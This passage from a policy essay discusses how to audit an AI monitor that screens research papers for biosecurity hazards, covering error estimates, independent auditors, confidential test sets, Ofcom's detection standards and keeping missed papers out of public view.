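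Leaving out the numbers would not prevent false confidence either. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had no recall figure but still believed they had found most of the relevant documents.

The opposite objection is that without a numerical error guarantee, nobody can hold the operator to account. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the plaintiffs received a description of the search but no error estimates, so they had little chance of showing that the search had failed. In the foreword to the protocol from The Future Society and IEEE, the retired judge John Facciola summarises a proposed test for admitting AI-produced evidence in court. One condition is that the error rate is known and not unacceptably high.

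The case for publishing error estimates is stronger than the case for penalising an operator whenever an estimate is low. Suppose a regulator required an estimated recall of at least 70%, based on a second search that finds 25 hazards. A monitor with a true recall of 72% would fail about 40% of the time by chance. The operator would also have a reason to define hazards more narrowly, or to choose specialists for the second search who look in the same places as the monitor.

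A regulator could instead penalise conduct that the operator controls, such as skipping a test, changing the definition during the year or withholding a poor result. It could also require the operator to correct any failure on a seeded test before relying on the monitor again. The seeded test is a fairer basis for a pass mark because the evaluator chooses how many hazards it contains. A monitor that catches 99% of papers with seeded hazards would have about a 78% chance of passing for all five types. A low recall estimate should lead to an investigation, since it may reveal a real fault.

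### Who should check

The people who built a monitor should not be the only ones who test it, since they could tune it to the test. An independent auditor, a confidential test set shared between monitors, and published summary figures could each provide part of the check.

An auditor with secure access can check the most. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues describe the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

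A research monitor should be easier to audit than an AI company, because most of its input is public. The auditor could download papers directly from the 12 sources and check whether they appear in the operator's collection. It could also draw the random sample without a list from the operator. It would still need the operator's cooperation to insert seeds after the download stage and to see the prompts, logs and dismissed papers.

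To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. If the government that receives the alerts appointed and paid the auditor, the operator could not choose a lenient one. But a government that had funded the monitor might also want a good result.

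A shared test set makes it possible to compare monitors. A close precedent in biosecurity is the software that DNA synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes an industry group's work on a prototype test set, which was difficult partly because definitions of risk were ambiguous. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a set of sequences without the labels, and every tool had a recall above 95%. Laird and colleagues traced the disagreements between tools to differences in their methods and in what counted as a sequence of concern.

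NIST has since published the sequences with their labels. That helps developers, but anyone can now tune a tool to the set, so it can no longer serve as a confidential test. Whoever runs a test set for research monitors should keep the papers secret, report only the number caught for each type of hazard, and replace any paper that an operator has seen.

The UK decided against a common test for accrediting software that detects terrorism and child abuse content. Ofcom had considered testing the software independently on the same data, but in May 2026 it advised the government to rely on an audit of each developer's own evidence. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) describes this advice as rejecting mandatory independent testing. The government published its standards in September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection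 of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

Under Ofcom's advice, developers must report their false-positive rate and show that their test data suit the product's purpose, but they don't all have to use the same data. Ofcom argues that even if it required particular data, it would have no straightforward way to know whether a developer had run the test honestly. That is a good reason not to let developers test themselves, but it doesn't apply when an auditor runs the test.

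Ofcom also separates accrediting a product in general from requiring a particular online service to use it. Before imposing that requirement, Ofcom will consider whether it needs an independent test of how well the product works with the service. Grossman and Cormack similarly distinguish vetting from validation, but their validation comes after the product is used, whereas Ofcom's test would come before. A research monitor needs more than an audit of documents, because its operator's evidence may include very few real hazards.

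### Who should see the misses

In a lawsuit, the party that requested documents can see what a search missed. Under Grossman and Cormack's model protocol, it receives a table showing how the expert labelled each sampled document and which group the document came from. It also receives copies of relevant documents that should have been handed over, except for privileged ones. The two sides then discuss whether the missed documents are important enough to justify more searching.

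Publishing the same table for a research monitor would be dangerous. The missed papers are already public, but a list of them would direct people to hazardous work that few had noticed. It would also show authors what kind of wording gets past the monitor.

Manlangit and colleagues published their dashboard of rules on biological AI tools, along with its code, but withheld the data files that link particular tools to risks. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest a redacted summary for the public and a full report for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

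The monitor's auditor could follow the same pattern, giving the full table to the operator and the responsible government office and only the model statement to the public. Broad categories would be safer than detailed ones, because a reader who learned that the monitor had missed one paper on a certain class of toxin in March might be able to identify the paper.

When the auditor confirms a missed hazard, it should send an alert immediately instead of waiting for the annual report. The operator can then add the paper to its fixed test set to check that later versions of the monitor catch it.
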